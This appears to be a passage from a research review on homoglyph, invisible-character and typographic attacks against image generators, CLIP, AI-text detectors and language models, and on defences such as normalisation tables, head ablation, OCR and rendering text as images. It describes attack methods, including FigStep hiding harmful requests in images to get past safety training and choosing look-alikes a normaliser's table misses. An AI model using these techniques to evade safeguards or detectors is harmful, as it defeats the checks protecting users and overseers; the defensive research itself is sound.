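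Neither kind of training takes much computation by the standards of the field. LEAF goes through 80,000 captions 30 times on a single graphics processor. At the speed measured for the small CLIP model, its search would take about 17 hours, compared with almost 26 days for the thorough search. The trained encoder runs as fast as the old one. Training requires access to the weights, so a customer who uses a commercial generator over the internet can normalise prompts but can't retrain the encoder. Both groups worked only with CLIP-type encoders, and their results may not carry over to generators that use T5, Gemma or Qwen.

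An encoder that has learned the mapping also protects people who don't use a normaliser. Struppek and colleagues note that the retrained encoder can replace the original in any application that uses it, because its vectors stay close to the original's.

In principle, training could also do less harm to other languages than a look-alike table. An encoder reads the whole prompt, so it could learn to treat the same omicron as an English o in "οf" and as a Greek letter in μουσείο. It would need training examples of both cases, and the unlearning experiment has so far covered only the English one.

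## Text inside images and models that read text as pixels

A multimodal model also receives words through pictures. If someone photographs a cat next to a note reading "Goose", the word reaches the model as pixels rather than code points, so a string normaliser has nothing to replace. Retraining the text encoder doesn't help either, because the word enters through the image encoder.

The note can still change the result, because when CLIP compares the photo with possible labels, the written word can shift the photo's vector enough that "goose" scores higher than "cat". *QuISE* (2026) credits Goh and colleagues with demonstrating this effect in 2021, and researchers now call such pictures typographic attacks. A likely cause is that web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front, so reading helps a model match pictures with captions. The correlation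 between visible words and captions becomes spurious when the user wants to know which animal is in the photo.

The problem also affects models other than CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% when photos contained misleading words. In SCAM's tests, words added by computer misled models in much the same way as handwritten ones, so the easier digital tests provide useful evidence about the effect of real notes.

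Text in images can also carry instructions. FigStep, an attack that *QuISE* describes, turns harmful requests into images of text to get past safety training designed for typed text. A service that normalises and checks only the typed prompt would miss these requests.

### Finding the parts of CLIP that carry written words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP's image encoder that pass on written words and switched them off (*Dyslexify*, ICLR 2026). The encoder cuts a picture into square patches and gives each one a vector. Another vector, the class token, collects information from the patches layer by layer through units called attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight and adds a weighted mix of the patches' contents to the class token. CLIP then compares the token's final value with the text.

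To see where written words enter the class token, the researchers pasted wrong labels onto pictures from ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of animals and objects. At every layer, they trained one simple classifier to predict the object from the class token and another to predict the pasted word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, then climbed steeply in the second half of the encoder and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model.

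The researchers then scored the heads on 10,000 photos that originally contained little text. They added words at the bottom centre, so they knew which patches contained writing. A head's score is

T = Σ over pictures of (attention to patches with writing) / (attention to all patches).

Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the class token, 0.42 on the patches with writing and 0.28 on the rest of the picture (invented numbers). This picture then adds 0.42/(0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6 to the head's score. In the smallest model, most heads did not put extra attention on the writing, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the encoder.

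A high score shows only that a head draws on the right part of the picture. To decide which heads to switch off, the program tests them in order of their scores:

1. It switches off the next head, in addition to those it has already chosen, and measures accuracy on pictures with and without misleading words.
2. If accuracy on the pictures with misleading words doesn't improve, it switches the head back on and skips it.
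3. If accuracy on ordinary pictures is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, it rejects the head and stops. Otherwise the head stays off.
4. It also stops after skipping ten heads in a row.

Switching off a head sets its contribution to the class token to zero and leaves the patch vectors unchanged. The program chose 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about a tenth of the heads in any model. No weights change, so the method needs no training.

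Another experiment supports the claim that these heads carry the written word. The misleading words influenced the prediction less when the researchers shifted the heads' attention from the patches to the class token, and more when they shifted it towards the patches.

### What switching the heads off achieves

The improvement of "up to 22.06%" reported in the abstract is in percentage points. ViT-G's accuracy on pictures with misleading words rose from 46.70% to 68.76%, a relative gain of about 47%. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five models, from smallest to largest, before and after switching off the heads. The last column shows accuracy on a word-reading test in which the model chooses from a short list.

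| Model | Misleading words | Misleading words, blurred instead | Ordinary pictures | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

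The method also worked on photographs with real sticky notes, though the program had not used such photographs to choose the heads. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 of these photographs, ViT-L's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only slightly, with the largest loss (1.74 points) in telling types of aircraft apart.

A test on medical images shows why someone might accept these drawbacks. Hufe and colleagues added misleading words to pictures of skin lesions, and the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma detector fell from 84.1% to 62.1% on one dataset. Switching off the chosen heads raised it to 81.4%.

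On ImageNet-100, however, a simpler defence gave higher accuracy than switching off heads for all five models. The researchers used text-detection software to find writing in each picture and then blurred it. Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. Detection and blurring have to run on every picture, while the heads need to be chosen only once for each model. The comparison used words in ordinary computer fonts, which are probably easier to detect than handwriting on a crumpled note.

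### Deleting a word is different from normalising it

Blurring removes the word and Dyslexify suppresses it, whereas a normaliser would keep it in a standard spelling. Losing the word is harmless for a classifier that has to recognise a cat. But if a photo shows two identical white jars labelled "salt" and "sugar", a model that ignores writing can't identify which one contains the salt. This is a wrong merge, and it affects any task that depends on reading, such as those involving road signs, receipts or medicine packets.

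Dyslexify also doesn't provide a normaliser's guarantee. Even in the largest model, accuracy was six points lower with misleading words than without them, so some of the written signal still got through. Hufe and colleagues recommend their altered models only where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of reading. Switching off heads is reversible, so a developer could keep both options. *QuISE* takes a more selective approach for models that answer questions about pictures, editing content irrelevant to the question.

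### Written labels in other vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about pictures pass the patch vectors to a language model instead of relying on the class token. Dyslexify leaves the patch vectors unchanged, so a word written in the image can still reach the language model.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, extended the approach to such models. They also replaced the search through labelled pictures. For each head, they draw random directions in its output space and check whether any of them responds to writing. If V is the amount of a direction that a patch contains, A the head's attention to that patch, and F the total amount that the head passes on, then the effect of slightly raising the patch's attention score is

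A × (V − F).

A patch gets a high value if the head attends to it and it contains more of the direction than the head's weighted average. When the patches with high values are the ones containing writing, the head is a candidate for removal. For question-answering models, Liu and colleagues set the head's output to zero, including its output for the patches. They report substantial gains on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading words. Removing the signal from the patches probably also makes it harder for the model to read text when a question requires it.

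Choosing a different encoder may help too. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models from seven families on written labels and other difficult pictures. SigLIP2 models were the most robust in almost every classification test. The researchers suspect that SigLIP2's training data explains this, but the models also differ in other ways. Misleading words also reduced accuracy in question answering and in outlining objects. Adding words changed BLIP2's outlines little, but they were already poor.

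Surprisingly, "robust" CLIP models, trained to withstand tiny changes to pixels, scored only 31.6% on the sticky-note photos, less than ordinary CLIP. Resistance to altered pixels may come with greater sensitivity to words, so anyone who combines such an encoder with LEAF's text encoder, as some of the LEAF experiments did, should test it on written labels.

### Drawing the prompt as a picture

The reading ability that Dyslexify suppresses can also help normalise typed text. A program can draw the prompt as an image for a model to read. If the font uses the same shape for the Latin A and the Greek Α, both versions of "A city in bright sunshine" become the same image. Drawing therefore groups characters by their shape in the font instead of by a look-alike table, and it gives the same guarantee for any model that reads the image. It covers exact homoglyphs that nobody has listed, as long as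 the font contains them.

Drawing the text as an image also removes a zero-width space inside "of", because the character has no shape. Software that draws Persian correctly preserves the effect of the zero-width non-joiner, without the special rules that a string normaliser needs.

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) applied an early version of the idea to single characters instead of whole prompts. In text-only experiments, they drew each of 30,000 Unicode characters on a 24-by-24-pixel grid and used the 576 brightness values as the character's vector. Characters that look the same therefore start with the same vector, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

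In a test of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, with half the characters replaced, the drawn vectors alone slightly lowered the score. Training on altered text raised it by about 12 points, measured relative to the score on clean text, and combining the two methods raised it by about 20. One weakness of the vectors was that they were compared pixel by pixel, so a small raised ˢ and an ordinary s counted as very different.

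Replacing each unusual character with the standard letter with the most similar drawing worked better than using the drawn vectors alone. When the attack added only one accent to each altered letter, this replacement restored almost the full score. It also damaged some foreign words in unaltered English text, as a look-alike table would. The bitmap costs in BERT-Defense are a more flexible version of the same comparison.

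### Reading the drawn text back into characters

Optical character recognition (OCR), the technology that reads scanned pages, can convert whole lines of text back into characters. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) proposed it as a general defence for text-only systems. Their program draws the input as an image, reads it with OCR and gives the resulting string to the original model, which needs no retraining.

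In one of their examples, a sentence displays as "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, preceded by an invisible character that reverses their order on screen. A translation system that received the code points put 4321 in its French translation. OCR would recover 1234, the number the reader sees.

The researchers tested the defence on an English-to-French translation model, using 500 altered sentences for each type of attack. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion characters, and most homoglyph attacks. However, it lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the OCR software sometimes misread ordinary letters. It misread homoglyphs more often, since many of them look slightly different from ordinary letters. Better OCR software would reduce both problems.

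Even one misread letter can matter for an image generator. OCR has to choose a code point for every shape, and the language setting can affect that choice. English-only software might replace Αθήνα with a meaningless string of Latin letters, while multilingual software could read the lone Α in the city prompt as Greek and reintroduce the look-alike character.

Small visible marks are a more serious weakness. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, added up to five accents or similar marks to a text and used an automatic search to find the most damaging ones. They attacked two systems that used OCR as a defence and a translation model that reads drawn text directly:

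| System | Measure | Unaltered text | With five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, then translation from English | chrF, a translation score | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| OCR, then detection of toxic comments | accuracy in % | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| Direct reading, translation from German | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |

People had little trouble with such text. When 194 participants retyped sentences containing added marks, between 93.3% and 97.9% got each sentence right.

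The researchers recommend deleting combining marks (U+0300 to U+036F) before drawing the text. This stops their attack, which adds the marks as separate code points. A letter such as ọ can also be stored as a single code point, and catching it would again require converting the text to NFD first. Deleting the marks after that conversion would damage Vietnamese text. The text therefore still needs a string normaliser before it is drawn, with the same risk of wrongly merging characters.

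### Replacing the tokenizer with an image encoder

In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) skipped the conversion back to characters. Their system, SeeTok, draws the prompt in small type on a long strip, and a multimodal model's image encoder turns the strip into vectors for the language model. The main tests used Qwen2.5-VL 3B, and the tasks involved only text.

The unmodified model could read drawn text but followed drawn instructions poorly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it scored 61.9% with typed questions and 32.3% with drawn ones. Training on 658,000 drawn instructions raised the score on drawn questions to 52.5%. Across five tasks, SeeTok averaged 37.8, slightly above the original model's 37.3 with typed text, mainly because of a large gain on one sentiment test.

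To test resistance to look-alikes, the researchers replaced letters in the MMLU questions with similar ones at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. Their examples are accented Latin letters, such as ê for e. At every rate, accuracy fell less with SeeTok than with the ordinary tokenizer. However, SeeTok scored more than nine points lower on the original questions, so it had less accuracy to lose before reaching the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean it answered more of the altered questions correctly.

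Xing and colleagues also compared the vectors of original and altered sentences. For "She sipped her coffee slowly, savoring the rich aroma and warmth", a version with several misspellings had a similarity to the original of 0.92 using SeeTok and 0.68 using the ordinary tokenizer. But a garbled version ending in "the rich people warmth and" still scored 0.86 using SeeTok. High similarity is useful for misspellings, but in this example the scores for misspellings and for a change that destroys the meaning are close.

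SeeTok does less harm to other scripts than conversion to Latin letters would. After training on the same translation data, it scored higher than the typed-text version for Russian (71.4 against 65.3 on COMET, a measure of translation quality) and Chinese (68.9 against 58.1), though slightly lower for German. In one question-answering test, the drawn text also needed 4.43 times fewer tokens and 70.5% less computation than typed text, whereas OCR adds a step to every prompt.

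### Which characters the font merges

The font determines which look-alike characters are drawn identically. Even the Latin and Cyrillic o differ slightly in some of the fonts that paultendo examined, so images of text containing them would differ too. If a font lacks several characters, it may show the same placeholder for all of them, much as a tokenizer can replace different unknown characters with the same unknown token.

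Xing and colleagues found that SeeTok's scores barely changed when they switched from its training font to Arial or Georgia. This shows that the model can read several fonts, but not that the same characters look alike in all of them. *When Vision Fails* adds that developers must publish the font, type size, image dimensions and rules for splitting long texts along with the model. A split in the middle of a word can cause errors.

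Struppek and colleagues inserted five characters into prompts for Stable Diffusion. In a suitable font, the Greek and Cyrillic letters would look identical to the Latin o. The Arabic ه has a different shape, the Korean ㅇ is usually a larger circle, and ọ has a dot. The two characters that changed Stable Diffusion's pictures of people the most, ㅇ and ọ, would therefore still look different from o when drawn as pixels. An image encoder might treat them as badly drawn o's, or it might have learned its own associations between letter shapes and places, since web photos of Korean streets contain plenty of Korean writing.

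No published study appears to have measured whether drawing the prompt reduces cultural shifts in generated images. The closest candidate is JanusPro, a model that both interprets and generates images. Xing and colleagues trained its smallest version to read drawn text, but they tested it only on trivia questions. It answered 42.7% correctly from typed text and, even after the training, only 35.2% from drawn text. If image generation suffered similarly, drawing prompts to protect against a few unusual characters would worsen the images generated from ordinary prompts.

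## How well normalisation withstands character substitution

Whether normalisation stops a look-alike attack depends on which characters the attacker uses, which look-alike table the normaliser contains, and whether the attacker has read that table. A table that catches more look-alikes may also change more text that no attacker has altered. No published study appears to have measured all of this for an image generator. The best evidence comes from text-only detectors, which judge whether a person or an AI system wrote a text.

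Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran the most detailed test. They scored nine detectors on English texts from two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They took 1,440 human-written and 720 AI-written texts from each collection and altered them with look-alike characters, invisible characters, extra spaces, synonyms and other changes.

### Why the human texts need altering too

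Most earlier tests altered only the AI-written texts and compared them with untouched human ones. Shill and Nandi altered both. If S is a detector's score, H the human texts, M the machine-written texts, and the subscript a marks an alteration, the two comparisons are

one-sided = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ)),

two-sided = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ)).

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human-written one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

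On a scale where unaltered human texts average 0 and unaltered AI texts average 1, inserting zero-width characters raised a detector's average score to about 2.3 for human texts and 2.4 for AI texts in one of Shill and Nandi's examples. The altered AI texts therefore stand out more than before from unaltered human texts, but hardly at all from human texts with the same invisible characters.

One of the nine detectors uses log-likelihood, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Its AUROC on unaltered RAID texts was 0.752. With zero-width characters, it rose to 0.996 in the one-sided comparison, which is the usual test, but fell to 0.576 in the two-sided one. A researcher who ran only the one-sided comparison would conclude that the attack had helped the detector.

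For each detector, the researchers also set a threshold that should flag 1% of unaltered human texts, using half of those texts to set it and the other half to check it. In this check, Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, flagged 6 of 720 texts. After the researchers added zero-width characters, it flagged 886 of 1,440 human texts, or 62%. This could harm innocent writers, since invisible characters can get into a text through formatting or copying.

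Across both collections, the one-sided comparison showed an apparent gain in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration, but none of these gains was significant in the two-sided comparison. A stronger detector did not solve the problem either. With a larger language model, Fast-DetectGPT did better on unaltered texts, but it flagged 99.9% of the RAID human texts with zero-width characters, compared with 2% before.

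### What cleaning restores

Shill and Nandi's normaliser deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes using a table of 47 entries, and then applies NFKC. It works almost perfectly against zero-width characters. Texts with these characters inserted shared practically no three-character sequences with the originals. Cleaning restored 97% of them exactly, and the rest differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the originals. Cleaning also reduced the share of human texts that the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged from 98.5% to 1.0%.

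On RAID texts with look-alike characters, cleaning brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its level on unaltered texts, depending on the detector. RADAR, the detector at 104%, had caught only 24% of the unaltered AI texts, so the extra 4% is about one more text in a hundred. Mady and colleagues also restored detection to its normal level by cleaning the texts to be judged.

A smaller experiment measured the table's effect separately from NFKC's. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced 20% of the characters in AI-written texts with look-alikes, and a detector based on the language model RoBERTa then missed 41% of the texts. NFKC left this figure at 41%, as expected, since it doesn't convert letters between scripts. A table of common look-alikes cut the figure to 2%.

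Creanga and Dinu measured only whether AI texts escaped detection, and their detector wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts even without any attack. The 2% therefore shows that the table undid the substitutions, but not that the detector is trustworthy. In the same experiment, when the researchers replaced 30% of the characters, a program that extracts verbs still ran on nearly all texts and gave no warning, but the overlap between the verbs it found before and after was only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

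### A table of 47 entries against Unicode's list

Shill and Nandi repeated the cleaning with Unicode's own list, which has 1,861 entries that map a character to a basic keyboard character. The results differ between the two collections:

| Measure | 47-entry table | Unicode's list |
|---|---|---|
| RAID: substituted characters restored | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| RAID: unaltered texts changed | 2.8% | 15.3% |
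| RAID: detection after cleaning, relative to unaltered texts | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| RAID: detectors that wrongly flagged more unaltered human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| DetectRL: substituted characters restored | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| DetectRL: unaltered texts changed | 0.8% | 2.0% |

On RAID, the long list restores hardly any more characters than the short table and changes over five times as many unaltered texts. Detection is better with the long list for three detectors, the same for two and worse for four. RoBERTa shows the largest difference, keeping 81% of its normal detection rate with the long list and 94% with the short table.

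The short table did well against RAID's attack, but its 47 entries, all but two of them Cyrillic or Greek letters, already cover almost everything that attack inserts. This weakens Shill and Nandi's conclusion that the larger table is worse. DetectRL's attack also uses other characters, and there the short table missed more than a third of the substitutions, while the larger table missed only 2%. The detection rates on DetectRL don't show which table is better, because that attack also replaces words.

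The long list may also have been blamed slightly too much for the false accusations. The version of the normaliser that used it also undid an attack with extra spaces, which a look-alike table can't do, so it apparently included a step that merges spaces. Adding such a step to the short table raised false accusations for one of the same four detectors, so the list itself is the likely cause for the other three.

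Some of the changes to unaltered texts involve characters other than letters. paultendo counted roughly 1,400 entries in Unicode's list that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit, so several hundred of the 1,861 must map to punctuation and other symbols. In an English text, these entries probably cause many of the changes. A developer who wants the wider coverage could start by removing them.

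Coverage per character can make a table look better than it is. If a table restores a share p of substituted characters and its misses are random, it fully restores a text with k substitutions with probability

pᵏ.

If a table covers 61.8% of look-alike characters and an attacker picks substitutes independently at random, the chance that the table catches every substitution is 62% for one, 38% for two and 9% for five. At 98.0% coverage, the chances are 98%, 96% and 90%. An attacker who changes several letters in a short prompt therefore has a fair chance of getting at least one past a table with moderate coverage, even without knowing which characters it covers.

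### One missing capital I

The 47-entry table restored 99.3% of the substituted characters in RAID, but only 31% of the texts matched the originals exactly. Shill and Nandi traced this to one missing entry. RAID's attack replaces a capital I with either the Greek Ι (U+0399) or the Cyrillic І (U+0406), and the table contains only the Greek one, so the Cyrillic letters stayed in the text.

If the attack picks one of the two letters at random each time, a text with one capital I has a one in two chance of being restored exactly, and a text with three has a one in eight chance. The cleaned texts still had an average similarity of 0.988 to the originals, measured by three-character sequences.

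A detector that reads several hundred words is unlikely to change its verdict over one Cyrillic І. An image generator with a short prompt might well change the picture. Suppose someone types "Ice on a lake" with the Cyrillic letter. The short table leaves it there. Unicode's list replaces it with a lower-case l, so the prompt becomes "lce on a lake", and the generator might leave out the ice, as DALL-E 2 left out Big Ben when one of its letters was Cyrillic. (The 99.9% restoration rate reported for Unicode's list is hard to reconcile with this error, because capital I accounts for all of the short table's misses on RAID.)

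Adding one more entry to the short table would correct the mistake, but someone has to notice the gap first. A test that reports only average similarity or detection rates can easily hide it.

### An attacker who has read the table

The averages so far apply to an attacker who picks characters without regard to the table. An attacker who has read the table needs only one look-alike character that it doesn't cover, and can use that character every time.

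Few researchers have tested how well normalisation withstands character substitution. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish text classifier for unsafe content, reports that six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions on average. A normaliser reduced this to 3.0%, and to zero for look-alike characters. But the paper calls the measurement "a partly closed loop" because it covers only alterations that the developers could generate themselves and doesn't include attackers who adapt to the defence.

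Bitton and colleagues came closest when they showed security specialists their normaliser's code. But many of the specialists' texts relied on typing errors and keyboard symbols, so the exercise provides little evidence about gaps in a look-alike table.

paultendo found 793 look-alikes missing from Unicode's list, but most are imperfect. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, only 21 scored at least 0.95, and two thirds fell between 0.70 and 0.80. The search was also incomplete. It left out Chinese and Korean characters, such as ㅇ, and couldn't compare 10,762 of its 23,317 candidates because no installed font could draw them.

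Unicode's list of look-alike characters lacks some that would fool many readers and includes others that would fool few. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) used a neural network to compare 116,294 characters from all scripts and predicted 8,452 look-alikes that Unicode had not recorded. Some were false alarms, and the total depends on a similarity threshold set by hand. An exact count may not be possible, because people disagree about what looks alike. In *ShamFinder* (2019), 28 participants judged 30 look-alikes of lower-case letters from Unicode's list. The participants found the characters confusing on average, but several looked clearly different from the letters they were listed as resembling.

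How closely a substitute character must resemble the original depends on who reads the prompt. A forged internet address has to fool a suspicious reader, while a replaced letter in the word "of" in a long prompt only has to go unnoticed at a glance. If one program passes the prompt to another, no person sees the substitution. The Korean ㅇ and the Arabic ه both changed Stable Diffusion's pictures, although neither is a perfect copy of o.

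Adding every rough look-alike to the table would catch more substitutions but damage text in other languages. *The new DDoS*, an undated blog post by paultendo about attacks on language models, uses test documents containing 14 characters chosen to get past Unicode's list and NFKC. Eleven of them are Latin letters, including ŧ for t and ƙ for k, so a script detector doesn't flag them either. paultendo's normaliser restored every altered word, but its table already contained these characters, so this is another case of testing a normaliser only on characters it already covers. And ƙ is an ordinary letter in Hausa, a West African language in which *ƙarya* means "lie" and *karya* means "break". Replacing ƙ with k to restore disguised English words makes these two Hausa words identical.

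A developer can keep adding entries to the table, but this work never quite ends because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, Unicode keeps growing and offers new substitutes for Latin letters. An English-only service could adopt a stricter policy of accepting a short list of characters and querying everything else, so that an attacker could not get around the list with an unlisted character. This policy would also query names and whole prompts written in other scripts, so it would be a poor choice for a general-purpose image generator. An encoder trained with a method such as LEAF might reduce the effect of characters the table misses, but that remains untested for look-alikes from other scripts.

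### Changing the words instead

Normalisation has no effect on an attacker who replaces whole words and uses only ordinary letters. In Shill and Nandi's test, synonym replacement changed about a fifth of the words in a typical text and preserved most of the meaning, with a similarity of 0.92 to the original. Binoculars detected 74% of the AI texts before the replacement and 30% after it. Normalisation restored none of the altered texts. Their similarity to the originals, measured by three-character sequences, was 0.689 before normalisation and 0.688 after it.

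The attack works by making texts less predictable, so it mostly harms detectors that measure predictability. RADAR and RoBERTa, which learned from labelled examples, lost less than 0.03 in AUROC. Creanga and Dinu got a similar result with a program that searched for the most damaging word replacements. For 49 of 50 texts, the program found no replacement that lowered their detector's score enough to be worth making.

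Replacing a word with a synonym in an image prompt can legitimately change the picture. Someone who replaces "house" with "cottage" usually wants a different building, so a normaliser that changed it back would wrongly merge the two. A malicious prompt-writing tool could exploit this by choosing words with strong cultural associations, such as "taverna" for "restaurant". However, the user can see such a word and object to it, unlike a Greek omicron in "of", which looks like the Latin "o".

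### How well language models read look-alikes unaided

The table would be less important if the model read every look-alike correctly, at least in generators that use a language model to process or rewrite the prompt. paultendo tested how well language models read look-alikes in English contracts and medical instructions. In the most heavily altered contract, where 57% of the lower-case letters were look-alikes, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still correctly interpreted the most important clause in all three runs. In the medical text, both understood all 28 instances of "not", even with more than half of the lower-case letters replaced.

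The successors to both models probably read such text at least as well. But the test had only a few documents and three to five runs of each version, and paultendo develops one of the recommended normalisers. Contracts and medical instructions are also full of standard phrases, which make the missing letters easy to guess, whereas image prompts are often shorter and more unusual.

GPT-5.2 needed 4,567 tokens to process the altered contract, instead of 881 for the original, because the tokenizer split each unusual character into several pieces. Similar growth could cut off the end of a prompt in a text encoder with a fixed number of positions. Mapping the characters back before tokenization prevents this growth, whether or not the model could have read them.

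GPT-5.2 also corrected the text without ever mentioning the strange characters while reviewing the contract, but it listed all the kinds of substitution when asked whether someone had tampered with the document. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the characters unprompted in four of five runs on one version. An image service that uses a rewriting model could therefore ask the model directly about odd characters and pass the answer on to the user.

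Guessing from context goes wrong when the text departs from a familiar pattern. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* tested a well-known textbook problem about an 8-gallon jug of water and two smaller ones, replacing the 8 with a look-alike of 6. People would read "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the original 8-gallon problem, apparently filling the gap from memory. The same mistake could occur with a request for an unusual number of objects, or for a familiar scene with one detail changed.

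The researchers found such an error for each of the 69 questions they tried, usually after one or two attempts. They first searched for look-alikes that the models failed to recognise and altered the questions where necessary, so this is a success rate for a determined attacker. It doesn't measure how often models misread look-alikes that occur by accident. More substitutions sometimes made the attack weaker. When the researchers replaced every 1 in a sum with the same look-alike of 7, ChatGPT read the character as π, treated it as a common factor and got the structure of the answer right. When they replaced only one of the 1s, it ignored the change and solved the original sum.

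Character substitution is harder to handle in Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified posts as harmful or harmless after some characters had been rewritten. Some were split into their components, so that 加 ("add") became 力口, and others were built from symbols in other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ. People could identify the original character in 99% of cases, even without context, but the models still correctly classified only 75.7% of the posts they had got right before the characters were changed.

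That figure overstates the damage somewhat. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many other decisions must have changed from wrong to right. Some posts were probably borderline, and human annotators often disagreed about them too. But misreading was part of the problem, since between 17% and 34% of the responses failed at the first step, copying out the visible text, depending on how strictly the researchers counted.

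Ten of the models could also read the posts as images. Using images raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after substitution from 76.2% to 80.7% for characters built from other scripts, but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.1% for characters split into components. Adding a warning about disguised characters to the instructions raised the figures by only one or two points.

A one-to-one look-alike table can't undo the split characters, because 力 and 口 are both ordinary Chinese characters. A rule that joined them whenever they appeared side by side would sometimes merge two separate words. Unlike a table, a language model can use the sentence to decide whether to join them.

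None of these tests involved image generation, where reading a word correctly is not enough. A model could recognise "οf" as "of" and still let the Greek letter influence the picture. Writing out a corrected prompt would remove the letter and its influence. However, some generators use a language model as their text encoder and pass its internal vectors to the image network, so the letter's associations may survive even when the model has read the sentence correctly.

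### The difference between raw and normalised text as a warning

A normaliser usually discards the original text. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, kept it and used the difference between the two versions as evidence of tampering. Their detector of AI-written text works in three steps:

1. It normalises the text x to get N(x).
2. It compares x with N(x) in several ways, including the number of edits between them, the overlap of their vocabularies, the share of words that differ, and the similarity of their sentence vectors.
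3. It gives these numbers to the classifier together with the original text.

For the city prompt with a Greek Α, x and N(x) differ by one edit in 25 characters (4%) and one word in five (20%). Their vocabulary overlap is 4/6, because four of the six distinct words across the two versions appear in both. A one-letter change can look small by one measure and large by another, which is a reason to use several.

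At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the detector caught 92.1% of AI texts with look-alikes. A version without these numbers, trained on altered texts in the ordinary way, caught 43.5%. But in the training that Teja and colleagues describe, all the altered texts were AI-written. A classifier can learn from such data that any alteration points to an AI author. It might then wrongly flag a human text that contains a few Cyrillic letters by accident, an error that Shill and Nandi's two-sided test reveals.

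Detection of paraphrased texts also improved, from 51.2% to 85.4%. Paraphrases contain no unusual characters for a normaliser to replace, so the comparison with a cleaned version can't easily explain this gain. The experiment doesn't show which of the added numbers caused it.

The warning misses the same substitutions as the normaliser. If the table lacks a character, then N(x) = x, every measure shows no difference, and the text appears clean. Teja and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately keep the difference small to future work. paultendo suggests comparing the number of tokens with the length of the text, which doesn't require a table. This would catch the contract with thousands of extra tokens, but it could miss a single Greek letter, which adds one or two at most. An untampered prompt in a language that the tokenizer handles badly could also look more suspicious than a tampered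 English one.

For an image service, the main difficulty is that the size of the difference doesn't show the writer's intention. A table that replaces Greek letters with their Latin look-alikes changes three of the 17 characters in "a street in Αθήνα", or 18%. By this measure, this honest prompt looks more than four times as suspicious as the city prompt. The difference is more useful for deciding when to ask the user than when to refuse or rewrite the prompt.

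### From text detectors to image generators

The restoration figures apply to image generators with little adjustment, because they measure how well cleaning restores the text, not how a program responds to it. For example, cleaning removes a zero-width character from an image prompt just as it does from an essay.

The detection rates apply much less well to image generation. A detector makes a single classification from hundreds of words, so a few leftover characters may do no harm. On RAID, cleaning could bring detection close to normal even though more than two thirds of the look-alike texts still contained an error. Exact restoration is the safer measure for image generation, since one letter can be enough to change the picture.

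The attacks on detectors also use the wrong characters to test normalisation for text-to-image models. Struppek and colleagues inserted five look-alikes of o into prompts. Shill and Nandi's 47-entry table contains only the Greek and Cyrillic ones, and neither the table nor NFKC converts the Arabic, Korean or accented Latin ones to o. A normaliser with near-perfect results on RAID would therefore leave in place the three characters that most changed Stable Diffusion's pictures of people.

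The figures for damage to unaltered text are too favourable as well. All the detector tests used English, and the short table changed 2.8% of English texts. It would change almost every Russian or Greek text, because its entries are common letters in those languages.

Speech generators may be a closer comparison than detectors, since they also have to produce something from each word. In *Pixel-TTS* (2026), look-alikes raised the word error rate of a speech generator with ordinary text input from 26.67% to 119.55% as the share of replaced characters grew. The rate can exceed 100% because the generator adds words. The rate for a version that reads the text as an image rose from 5.00% to 34.88%. The experiment didn't include a normaliser, but it shows that a generator can fail badly on text that the language models in paultendo's test read without trouble.

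An experiment on image generators would also need to test both prompts that match the letter's culture and prompts that don't. If researchers added a Greek omicron only to prompts for Greek towns, the pictures might match the prompts better than before, and the letter would seem to help. Adding the same letter to a prompt for a Norwegian town would reveal the problem by making the town look Greek.
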